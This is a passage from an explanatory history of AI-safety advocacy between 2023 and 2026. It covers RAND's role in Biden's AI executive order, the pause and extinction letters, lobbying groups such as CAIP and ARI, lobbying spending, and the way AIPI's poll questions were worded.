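| Suppliers must screen DNA above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers screening, with no minimum length. Research funders must make their grantees buy from suppliers that follow it | Weaker version |

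Section 4 therefore deals with five of the six subjects, so Cruz's claim is roughly right about the topics. It is wrong about the policies, because Section 4 adopts none of the recommendations in full.

Alstott's proposal differed most from the order on independent assessment. He compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, and told Hassan that the government could give a model "a green light or a red light". Under the order, a company that found its model dangerous had to tell the government, but could still release the model.

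The thresholds are mixed evidence. Alstott suggested regulating models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which he described as several times more than any AI system had used by then. The order used the same figure for its reporting rule.

For computing clusters, Alstott's example was 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or twice that with less precise arithmetic. The order's limit was equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, five to ten times the number in Alstott's example.

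The limits of presidential power probably explain some of the weakening. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand reports from AI companies. Licensing models or holding them back would probably have needed a new law, so the absence of these measures does not prove that the White House disliked them.

### Why the similarities do not show who wrote it

Even an exact match would not prove that RAND wrote the order. Alstott's testimony was public for almost six weeks before Biden signed, so a drafter could have copied the 10²⁶ threshold from it without speaking to him. Alternatively, if Alstott was already discussing drafts with the White House in September, his testimony may have reflected what officials were planning.

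Many of the ideas had other sources too. CLTR had asked the British government in 2021 to make DNA suppliers screen their orders, and Murdick and Allen both raised DNA or pathogen controls at the same hearing as Alstott. Heim, then at GovAI, had co-written a 2023 proposal for identity checks on people who rent large amounts of compute. The order's rules on foreign cloud customers built on an order Donald Trump had signed in January 2021. In his message to Congress, Biden presented the rules as a response to an existing national emergency over cyberattacks.

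These other sources weaken the case that RAND invented the policies, but many of them belonged to the same community. Muehlhauser's April 2023 list had much in common with Alstott's testimony, and he recommended grants to RAND, GovAI and CSET. If a drafter had consulted all three organisations, their agreement would have been weaker evidence for a policy than it seemed, because they shared a main funder and often discussed ideas with each other.

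Earlier drafts of the order, with the names of the people who changed them, could settle how much RAND wrote, but they have not been published. The best evidence for now is RAND's acknowledgement that it helped and Politico's report of written drafts. These make it likely that RAND had real influence on section 4, but do not show that it controlled the section.

### The dispute over RAND's independence

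Hiday told Politico that "strict guidelines" stopped any funder from influencing RAND's analysis, and that Open Philanthropy's money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations about AI. According to a note attached to Alstott's testimony, RAND's safeguards include training staff to avoid conflicts of interest, screening new projects for them and requiring disclosure.

Bordelon replied that a funder can have influence without dictating conclusions. He said Open Philanthropy usually attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted studied, but its grants were so large that think tanks found them hard to refuse. In his account, researchers who thought the evidence for catastrophic risk was weak then became reluctant to say so publicly. He feared an "echo chamber" in which many organisations named the same problem as the most urgent.

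RAND's rules are designed to catch donors who interfere with a report. They offer less protection against the problem Bordelon described, because researchers can do honest, careful work on a study that exists only because a donor was interested in its subject. Government clients also shape RAND's agenda this way, though voters have some control over governments.

Some of RAND's own staff shared the concern. Politico obtained a recording of a meeting at which employees questioned the organisation's work on AI. According to Schreckinger, some worried that RAND had become a vehicle for putting effective altruism's ideas into policy. The recording does not show how many employees agreed with the criticism.

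Matheny's position at Anthropic made matters worse. In September 2023 he became one of five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to choose some of its directors. RAND reviewed the appointment for conflicts of interest, and Hiday called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee", meaning that he would not profit if Anthropic did well. But he still had a responsibility to an AI company while his staff advised the White House on rules that would apply to it.

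Cruz's letter describes Matheny as a current trustee, but he had left by then. Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. That was sensible, though he did it after Biden had signed the order.

Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, because neither company controlled it, though it had ties to both. His letter was more accurate about personal connections. Matheny sat on Horizon's board, and Tasha McCauley, a GovAI adviser who had left OpenAI's board in November 2023, held a part-time research post at RAND.

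### What survived the repeal

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it, according to the text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The duty to report powerful models and large clusters lost its legal basis. Two RAND researchers had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and advised Congress to consider more permanent laws. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter as evidence that RAND wanted more regulation.

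DNA screening had more support in the new administration. In May 2025 Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework that came out of Biden's order, rather than abolishing it.

The government's interest in testing frontier models also returned. *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era* (Fortune, May 2026) reported that Trump's advisers, who had attacked Biden's approach as too burdensome, were about to adopt much of it. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's. The order expands voluntary oversight of advanced models for national security reasons but does not require a licence or government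 approval before release, so Alstott's central proposal of April 2023 was still missing from federal policy.

### RAND's AI work in 2026

RAND has since combined TASP with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological risks, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND's *Staff* page lists Sella Nevo as CAST's founding director and does not list Alstott among its leaders. CAST runs Canary, the model-testing project it shares with METR, and studies the security of AI systems, their demand for energy and the use of compute in policy. It is also developing AI "analysts" that could do some of its research. According to RAND, donors pay for much of CAST's work, and its researchers choose many of their own projects.

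Open Philanthropy remained an important donor, giving RAND at least another $16 million in 2024 and 2025, including $6 million for TASP and the $2.5 million in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Matheny again decided how to spend it.

CAST belongs to a larger division for global and emerging risks, which also includes the China centre that the 2023 gift helped to start and a centre on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In January 2026, the division's former head, Jim Mitre, took charge of all RAND's research in the United States (RAND, 2026). Matan Chorev, a former State Department official, became head of the division that March, with Matheny still chief executive (RAND, 2026).

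The division has also widened its range of subjects. In November, *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reported on 26 exercises in which participants had to respond to severe economic disruption caused by advanced AI. Participants discussed what governments would need to prepare in case AI threatened jobs, economic stability and public trust in institutions.

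## Public letters and the first lobbying and protest groups, 2023

Alstott had asked people to keep his licensing plan off the public internet. Others concerned about catastrophic AI risk went public that spring with two open letters, which newspapers around the world covered. Within a year of the first letter, five new groups were lobbying, advertising or protesting.

### The Future of Life Institute's letter

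OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include every major developer, and that governments impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly.

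Work on less powerful AI could continue during the pause. Companies and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. FLI wanted systems built under these rules to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". It also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

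FLI's page for the letter shows 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed on 29 March (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, 2023). Other signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. A few early signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping.

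No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked most of the technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. FLI had indeed not defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used for that model, so even a competitor willing to pause could not have known where to stop. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, in March, before the letter came out.

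Some critics thought FLI was worried about the wrong things. The first work its letter cited was a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors replied that FLI was distracting people from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination.

The letter was advocacy, but most of it was not lobbying in the tax-law sense, because FLI addressed its main request to companies. The demand for a government moratorium came closer to lobbying, though FLI named no bill.

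### The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a much shorter text, a single sentence in which the signers declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research, field-building and advocacy, led by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.2 million in late 2022, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

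The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 people had signed by the first day. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Bengio signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, joined him. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta's leadership had signed. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided FLI's problem with fake names.

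In its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said it wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. A researcher who privately feared extinction could now see that many respected colleagues had publicly expressed the same fear.

CAIS got such a broad list of signatories by asking for very little. The statement proposed no law, test or pause, so an executive who opposed licensing could sign it as easily as someone who wanted to ban the technology. It helped make the subject respectable but gave officials no guidance on what to do next.

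Jason Green-Lowe, who later ran the Center for AI Policy, thought the movement wasted the opportunity. In a May 2025 appeal for donations, he wrote that Congress had panicked in spring 2023 after warnings from people such as Bengio and Altman, but that the movement had neither a concrete policy nor a network of advocates. This is a little harsh, since Muehlhauser had published his 12 ideas in April and Alstott was already showing congressional staff a licensing plan. But Muehlhauser himself had said that none of his ideas was detailed enough to enact.

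### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) began in Washington in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. Thomas Larsen was its first chief executive, Green-Lowe its legislative director and Jakub Kraus its chief operating officer. Much of the original team left after CAIP made its first professional hires that winter, and Green-Lowe, a former product safety lawyer, took over as director. Larsen later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI.

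As a 501(c)(4), CAIP could endorse candidates as well as lobby. Its first funding came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a programme that Jaan Tallinn backed. Impala's summary of its tax filings shows revenue of $673,200 for the 2024 filing year. No donor supplied half or more of that, which was true of few other organisations in this history.

In its launch announcement, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) said it wanted the US government to be able to press a "stop button for AI". A new federal authority would license advanced systems, monitor the chips used to train them and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. CAIP thought governments would probably need to prevent unsafe AI development for several years. It also told officials openly that it was worried about human extinction, whereas many other groups were building up influence to use later.

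Most of CAIP's work was meeting people. Its lobbyists aimed to have a half-hour meeting about once a quarter with most of the congressional staff who handled AI. By May 2025 they had held 406 meetings, and Green-Lowe was surprised by how many staff had never heard that AI might cause a catastrophe. The group also held happy hours and gave briefings on subjects such as AI and music, mainly to meet staff who would not otherwise have known about CAIP. In February 2025 it brought 14 university teams to Congress to demonstrate AI risks.

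### CAIP's model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) published its *Model Legislation* on 9 April 2024. It was a complete draft law that any member of Congress could adopt in whole or in part, and it would have required permits for advanced AI. A year later CAIP rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans. The new version relied more on private auditors and less on a government agency.

- **Audits.** A developer of the most advanced general-purpose systems would have to hire a private auditor. A small government office would check the audit, and could block the system's release if it was not satisfied.
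- **Liability.** If several companies contributed to a catastrophe, a victim could recover the full damages from any one of them. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf, and groups of people could sue if they had lost at least $1 billion.
- **Hardware.** The largest data centres would have to meet security standards and check their customers' identities. Wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter.
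- **Emergencies.** The government could act at once if an AI system was causing catastrophic harm or escaping human control.

The audit rule addressed a problem ARC Evals had faced in 2023, when it could not test the final version of GPT-4. An evaluator has little bargaining power if the company can skip the evaluation. Under CAIP's bill, the company would need an evaluation before it could release anything, so the evaluator could insist on proper access.

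The usual objection was that such rules would help China catch up. Green-Lowe replied that the security and customer checks would slow the flow of American technology to China, which would more than make up for the time spent on audits. He also thought delay would do harm only if a recklessly built superintelligence would adopt its makers' values anyway and China was so close behind that three extra weeks of testing would lose the race. He considered both unlikely. His first argument depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which he did not estimate.

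Congress did not take up the bill. CAIP had more success with small changes to other people's bills. Green-Lowe wrote that three congressional offices accepted its edits, such as one giving a safety office more power, but he would not name the offices because doing so would break Washington's conventions. None of the three bills passed. CAIP was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop identity checks for customers buying synthetic DNA.

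### The Action Fund and California's SB 1047

In 2023 CAIS set up a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists two employees and $718,870 in revenue for that year. Revenue rose to $3.58 million in 2024, according to Siviq, another site that compiles tax filings.

The Action Fund's most important campaign was for SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The Action Fund co-sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organisations that often propose the idea, help draft it and organise support.

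SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Biden's executive order used the same computing threshold for its reporting rule, but SB 1047 would have required much more than reports. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

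OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic criticised the early version, then wrote in August that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. By then Wiener had dropped a planned state agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Musk supported the bill, as did many Hollywood actors.

Opponents also said Hendrycks had a conflict of interest. He had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the law. He gave up his stake in July 2024, while the bill was still before the legislature.

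The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. Green-Lowe believed pressure from California's members of Congress also influenced him.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require audits, and it has no duty to take reasonable care like the one in SB 1047. The Action Fund and its allies had failed to get the stronger law, but their campaign had given California a detailed proposal to narrow.

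### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also a 501(c)(4). ARI registered to lobby in March 2024, slightly later than the others. Open Philanthropy recommended a large grant to it.

ARI hired people who already knew Congress. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists two lobbyists. Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam had worked at the White House budget office and as chief economist of the Senate's homeland security committee.

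Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made more moderate requests than CAIP. Its disclosure for July to September 2024 described its subject as the responsible governance of AI and other new technologies (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). The only legislation it named was the annual spending bill that funds the Commerce Department and other agencies. The department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI. Green-Lowe listed funding for NIST and for a national supply of computing power for researchers among the causes ARI was better placed than CAIP to promote.

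ARI also worked on harms that people already faced, so it could find allies among legislators who were not interested in extinction risk. In September 2026 it announced new staff to work with legislators in all 50 states on risks from frontier AI and threats to workers and families, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

### PauseAI and Control AI

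PauseAI was one of two European groups that took their demands to the public. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in spring 2023 and later registered it as a Dutch foundation. Its members want an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control.

PauseAI held a small first protest outside Microsoft's Brussels office in May 2023. Volunteers later demonstrated in several countries at once, usually before an international AI summit. In June 2025 they held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model. The group has relied on volunteers and private donors, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported the movement. Holly Elmore's PauseAI US combines protest with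 lobbying. By 2025 it had more than 15 local groups and had met policymakers over 100 times.

Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at the London AI company Conjecture, founded the nonprofit Control AI in 2023. Tallinn is one of its backers. Its first campaign, around the Bletchley summit, opposed letting companies continue to scale up their models under policies they had written themselves, including the responsible scaling policies that ARC Evals had just promoted. Control AI then urged the EU to keep general-purpose models within the AI Act, and in 2024 it campaigned for a ban on deepfakes.

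Control AI uses polls, advertising and videos, and has also become a persistent lobbying group. Its staff brief British legislators one at a time and ask them to sign a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI, but Britain still had no frontier AI law in October 2026.

### What the groups and the companies spent

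American lobbyists must report their spending every quarter. The table compares the new groups' disclosures with those of three companies they wanted Congress to regulate.

| Organisation | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| CAIP | Nearly $100,000, all from October to December | A little over $300,000 |
| CAIS Action Fund | Nearly $100,000, all from October to December | Part of $2.4 million in total spending |
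| ARI | Not yet registered | $230,000 from July to September alone |
| OpenAI | $260,000 | $1.76 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $11.4 million | $13.1 million |
| Meta | $19.2 million | $24 million or $26.3 million |

The CAIP figure for 2024 is an estimate based on Legis1, a lobbying tracker, which counted $483,720 in CAIP disclosures from December 2023 to early 2025. The estimate excludes the nearly $100,000 from 2023 and the first quarter of 2025. The company figures cover lobbying on all subjects, including privacy and competition law, and come from PowerMap (2026), except the lower figure for Meta in 2024, which comes from Green-Lowe. The Action Fund's work on SB 1047 is missing from the federal disclosures because California keeps its own records.

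In late 2023, the safety groups CAIP and the Action Fund together spent about $200,000 on lobbying in three months, more than OpenAI, which averaged $65,000 a quarter that year. But Meta and Alphabet spent nearly 40 times as much as the two groups in an average quarter. OpenAI increased its spending almost sevenfold in 2024.

*AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023, a rise of 41%, though the article gives it as 141%. The technology industry employed only a fifth of the lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to Public Citizen's *AI Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*. Other employers included banks, hospitals and telephone companies.

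Lobbying disclosures show little of what a group asked for. CAIP registered to support legislation that reduces catastrophic risks from advanced AI, but ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc* lists only one bill, the AI Labeling Act of 2023, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. CAIP's own bill had not been introduced, so it had no number to report.

### Politico's account and the replies

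On 23 February 2024, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, which described direct lobbying by CAIP and the Action Fund as an escalation. Bordelon wrote that groups worried about extinction had until then mostly used think tanks and congressional fellowships. He pointed out that their money came from organisations with close ties to the AI industry, and named Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants.

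The critics in Bordelon's article called the campaign a well-funded "smokescreen". Like Raji four months earlier, they objected to licensing and to the neglect of present harms. Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, replied that people were still neglecting the risks of AI and that the technology might develop faster than efforts to control it.

The commentary *Once You See the Big Tech Bias* attacked Politico for concentrating on groups sceptical of the rush to build human-level AI. It estimated that the other side was outspending them by at least 200 to one. The ratio depends on which companies and subjects one counts. Lobbying totals also leave out the tens of millions of dollars that Open Philanthropy gave to CSET, RAND and Horizon, which accounted for more of this community's influence in Washington than CAIP did.

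Later events weakened the charge that the groups were working for the largest companies. Within months, Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a loose campaign against strict AI rules, led by IBM and Meta, that also included Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by frontier models, now said he would need to know exactly what harm a law was meant to prevent.

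Microsoft backed a bill on testing AI systems, and OpenAI backed one to create a government centre for AI research. But OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which would have imposed real duties on them. Their opposition is evidence against the claim that licensing and audits would mainly benefit large companies. The critics' point about attention still holds, because congressional staff have limited time and CAIP's 406 meetings used some of it.

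### How CAIP lost its funding

In 2024 CAIP found it easier to raise money than to spend it. Several donors each gave six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took about 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for a year took one hour.

CAIP reached its full size of ten people in January 2025, just as its income fell by more than half. By May it had about $150,000 left and needed $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and six other funders or individuals had turned it down. Some told Green-Lowe that they no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not worth funding. None gave him a specific criticism of its work.

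He gave CAIP 30 days to find new donors. It did not find enough, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that CAIP had shut down for lack of funding.

CAIP's own mistakes probably contributed. It had hired quickly and put some people in jobs that did not suit them, and two members of the founding team left early, partly because of disagreements about its direction. One commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that press coverage had made federal policy work riskier for well-known donors. Another suspected that funders with links to AI companies avoided groups that might slow those companies down, but was not confident and noted that Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had supported CAIP. Green-Lowe argued that the whole field gave too little money to advocacy.

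ARI and the Action Fund survived. ARI had a broader agenda and more experienced lobbyists, and the Action Fund had the support of an established research charity. CAIP had less money and fewer allies, and had made the most detailed demands on Congress.

### Pause or testing rules

The new groups agreed that frontier AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether to ask for a halt. PauseAI asked for one, as did FLI in its letter. CAIP, the Action Fund and ARI supported rules that would let development continue, though CAIP wanted much stricter rules than ARI did.

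People who wanted a pause distrusted tests because, as ARC Evals had acknowledged, tests can miss dangerous abilities. If nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, a company could pass every test and still build one it cannot control. Testing rules might then do harm by making continued development look safe. Campaigners such as Elmore also thought advocates had a duty to say plainly what they believed would prevent a catastrophe.

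Green-Lowe accepted part of this. He wrote that a global moratorium on superintelligence research would probably protect people better than mandatory audits, if governments could agree on one and enforce it. But when CAIP's lobbyists raised a ban or pause with congressional staff, they got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When they raised audits, staff invited them to return, meet more senior staff and suggest edits to bills.

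He also argued that rules like CAIP's had to come before a halt. If the government ordered a halt tomorrow, it would not know who owned the advanced chips, who was renting data centres or which models counted as advanced. It would have to hire experts and agree on standards, which he thought would take at least several months. Reporting rules would let it start that work now.

A commenter on his appeal countered that advocates who soften their message to "get in the right rooms" may find that nobody listens when they say what they mean, because they gained access by staying quiet. CAIP had softened its own emphasis. At its launch it said that governments would probably have to prevent unsafe development for several years, but by 2025 it said that it did not advocate a pause, only the ability to impose one.

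Others doubted that any achievable pause would help. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote in October 2023 that he would pause AI worldwide if the decision were his, but was much less sure about a partial pause. The most careful companies might stop while reckless ones caught up. Developers could also keep buying chips during a six-month pause, then train much larger models immediately afterwards.

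The disagreement was therefore partly about politics and partly about what tests can prove. Evidence on the politics has been mixed. PauseAI US got its meetings with policymakers, and Control AI won signatures from legislators, so at least some politicians were willing to listen. FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, has more than 134,000 signatures, over four times as many as the 2023 letter. But signing requires little of legislators or the public. By late 2025, these campaigns had produced one notable law, California's SB 53, which was weaker than what supporters of safety rules had requested, and no government had ordered a pause.

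### From lobbying to elections

In 2024, CAIP endorsed two candidates for Congress who promised to promote AI safety. One of them, the New Jersey Republican Tom Kean Jr., later wrote to AI companies to ask whether they were keeping their voluntary promises on security.

Much larger sums followed in August 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favours faster AI development and lighter regulation. In response, Carson of ARI and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First Action. Wikipedia's *Public First Action* describes it as a 501(c)(4) that supports transparency, safeguards and export controls on advanced chips.

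Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In 2024 critics had accused safety groups of serving AI companies, mostly because of their donors' investments, but this time an AI company was paying directly. Anthropic wanted regulation that OpenAI's president was spending money to prevent, so the AI industry no longer had a single position for a campaign group to serve. Spending on AI lobbying also reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), and both Anthropic and OpenAI set new highs for their own spending in the first quarter of 2026.

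## The AI Policy Institute and the use of opinion polls, 2023

A campaign is more persuasive if it can show politicians that voters agree with it. In August 2023 Daniel Colson launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that would commission polls about AI and take the results to lawmakers and journalists. Colson had co-founded Reserve, a company offering financial services in countries with high inflation, and had researched military theory and catastrophic risk.

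The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was unusually open about its plan in the press release for its first poll, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*. It thought the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and recommend legislation. Its core mission was to show that the public had valid concerns about AI and wanted regulation. It planned to become known in Congress as an expert through its polling, and to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It expected politicians to see an advantage in slowing AI down, because most voters wanted that, but admitted that voters still cared more about other issues.

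AIPI had therefore decided what it wanted to show before it published any data. That is a reason to look closely at its poll questions, though it does not make the polls wrong.

### The first poll

YouGov surveyed 1,001 registered voters online for AIPI from 18 to 21 July 2023. The table gives the main results, using the wording recorded in AI Impacts' catalogue *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, last updated January 2024).

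| Question or statement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Excited or concerned about AI | 62% concerned, 21% excited, 16% neutral |
| "We should go slowly and deliberately" or "We should speed up development" | 82% slowly, 8% speed up |
| "We should slow down the development and deployment of artificial intelligence" or "We should more quickly develop and deploy artificial intelligence" | 72% slow down, 12% more quickly |
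| "AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event" | 28% extremely likely, 25% very likely, 33% somewhat likely, 7% not at all likely |
| Concern that AI threatens "the existence of the human race" | 24% extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned, 18% not at all concerned |
| The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction | 70% agree, 11% disagree |
| Technology executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate" on AI | 82% agree, 13% disagree |
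| A federal agency to regulate the use of AI | 56% support, 14% oppose |
| Licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models | 64% support, 13% oppose |
| "A legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" | 49% support, 25% oppose |

AIPI emphasised how similar the two parties were, reporting that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Its overall figure of 76% included everyone who was at least "somewhat" concerned. Only 43% were extremely or very concerned. Of the seven possible risks YouGov asked about, voters worried most about someone using AI to hack their personal data.

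### Mistakes in the published figures

The press release puts the share of voters who believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe at 83% in its opening lines but at 86% in its list of findings. The list is right, because the three "likely" answers add up to 86%, and the gap is too large to come from rounding.

The release also says that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. No single question produced both numbers, and AIPI seems to have taken them from separate questions. Its website gives 82% and 8%, along with the mistaken 83%. News reports on the day of the launch also differed. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* gave 72% for slowing AI, while the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* gave 82%.

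The numbers on AIPI's website come from the same question, but AIPI describes it wrongly. Respondents chose to "go slowly and deliberately", which AIPI reports as wanting to slow AI development down. Someone who thinks companies are already being careful could choose that option without wanting them to slow down. When the poll asked directly about slowing down, agreement was ten percentage points lower.

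### What the margin of error covers

AIPI reported a margin of error of ±3.3 percentage points. This means that if YouGov repeated the survey many times with new samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.3 points of the true figure. For a simple random sample of 1,001 people, the margin is widest when opinion is evenly split:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,001) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 points

The rest comes from weighting. According to EMARKETER's *Are US Voters Excited or Concerned About the Growth of AI?* (2023), YouGov weighted the sample by gender, age, race or ethnicity, education and region. If too few young men respond, for example, the pollster counts each of them as more than one person. This makes the sample more like the electorate, but the result depends more heavily on fewer people. A random sample of about 880 would give the same margin of 3.3 points.

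Heavier weighting can widen a poll's margin of error by more than a larger sample narrows it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults and still had a margin of error of ±3.48 points, because weighting multiplied the variance of its results by 1.67.

The margin does not cover every source of error. YouGov's respondents are volunteers on an online panel, and weighting may not remove every difference between them and other voters. It also leaves out the effect of question wording, which mattered much more.

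### How wording changed the results

Neither of AIPI's questions about speed offered the option of continuing at the same pace. When the polling company Public First offered it in March 2023, it was the most popular answer: 39% wanted AI development to continue at around the same pace, 33% wanted it slower and 11% wanted it faster. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists these results alongside AIPI's. Few people in either poll wanted faster AI development, but only AIPI's found a majority for slowing down.

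In January 2024 another pollster, Verasight, gave respondents an argument for slowing AI development and one for speeding it up, and let them choose neither. Its *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* (2024) reports that 47% leaned towards slowing AI, 24% towards speeding it up and 29% towards neither.

Support for a pause varied just as much. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. With that introduction, 69% did. Eight days later, YouGov ran a follow-up survey with changed questions and found 58% support. Rethink Priorities, which gave arguments for and against a pause on AI research, found 51% support. AIPI asked about a "legally enforced" pause and found 49%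 support.

The highest and lowest of these results are 20 points apart, about six times AIPI's margin of error. The surveys also differed in date and in whether they questioned voters or all adults, so wording may not explain the whole gap. AIPI asked one of the more demanding questions, which is evidence that it did not always choose the wording most likely to help its cause.

Polls that used identical wording found different levels of agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement. AIPI found 70% agreement, compared with 59% in a Rethink Priorities survey and 55% in a YouGov survey, both in June. The answer options and earlier questions in a poll can affect how people respond to a statement.

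Offering a middle option also changes how worried people seem. The Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that its 11,201 respondents could say they were equally concerned and excited about AI. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 10% were more excited than concerned, both about ten points below AIPI's figures.

Other AIPI results were better supported. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, so AIPI's figure of 82% who distrusted technology executives might have been too high. But when Ipsos asked in June 2023 whether people trusted AI developers to act responsibly, 83% did not.

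### The case for and against an advocate's polls

AIPI argued that politicians needed to know more about what their constituents thought. Companies could afford many more lobbyists than the safety groups could, and voters rarely contact Congress about a subject as new as AI was in 2023. A poll can show a legislator that regulating AI would be less unpopular than an industry lobbyist might suggest.

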